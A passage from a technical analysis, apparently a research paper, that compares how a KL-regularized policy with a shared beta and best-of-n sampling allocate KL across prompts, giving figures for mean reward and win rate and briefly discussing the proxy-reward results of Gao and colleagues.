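For normal rewards, allocation multiplies the reward gain by √(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of σ across prompts divided by its mean. This is an increase of 2% for c = 0.2 and 41% for c = 1. Yang and colleagues avoid this effect in their theory by giving every prompt the same KL limit, but the experimental curves they describe average the KL over prompts.

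Best-of-n could match the shared β's allocation of KL across prompts by varying n, but it would need about 8 draws on each prompt with σ = 1 and about 110,000 on each of the others. If the average has to stay at 1,000 draws per prompt, the best split is roughly 500 and 1,500, which raises the mean reward by only about 1%.

The ranking reverses on win rate. At the same average KL, the policy with the shared β wins 86% of the time on the prompts with σ = 1 and 99.9% on the others, for an average of 93%. Best-of-1,000 wins 99.9% of the time on both groups of prompts.

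Allocation also makes the result of Gao and colleagues more striking. An exact tilt would have had an allocation advantage over best-of-n in mean proxy reward, in addition to its usual advantage, yet their trained policies still needed far more KL than best-of-n.
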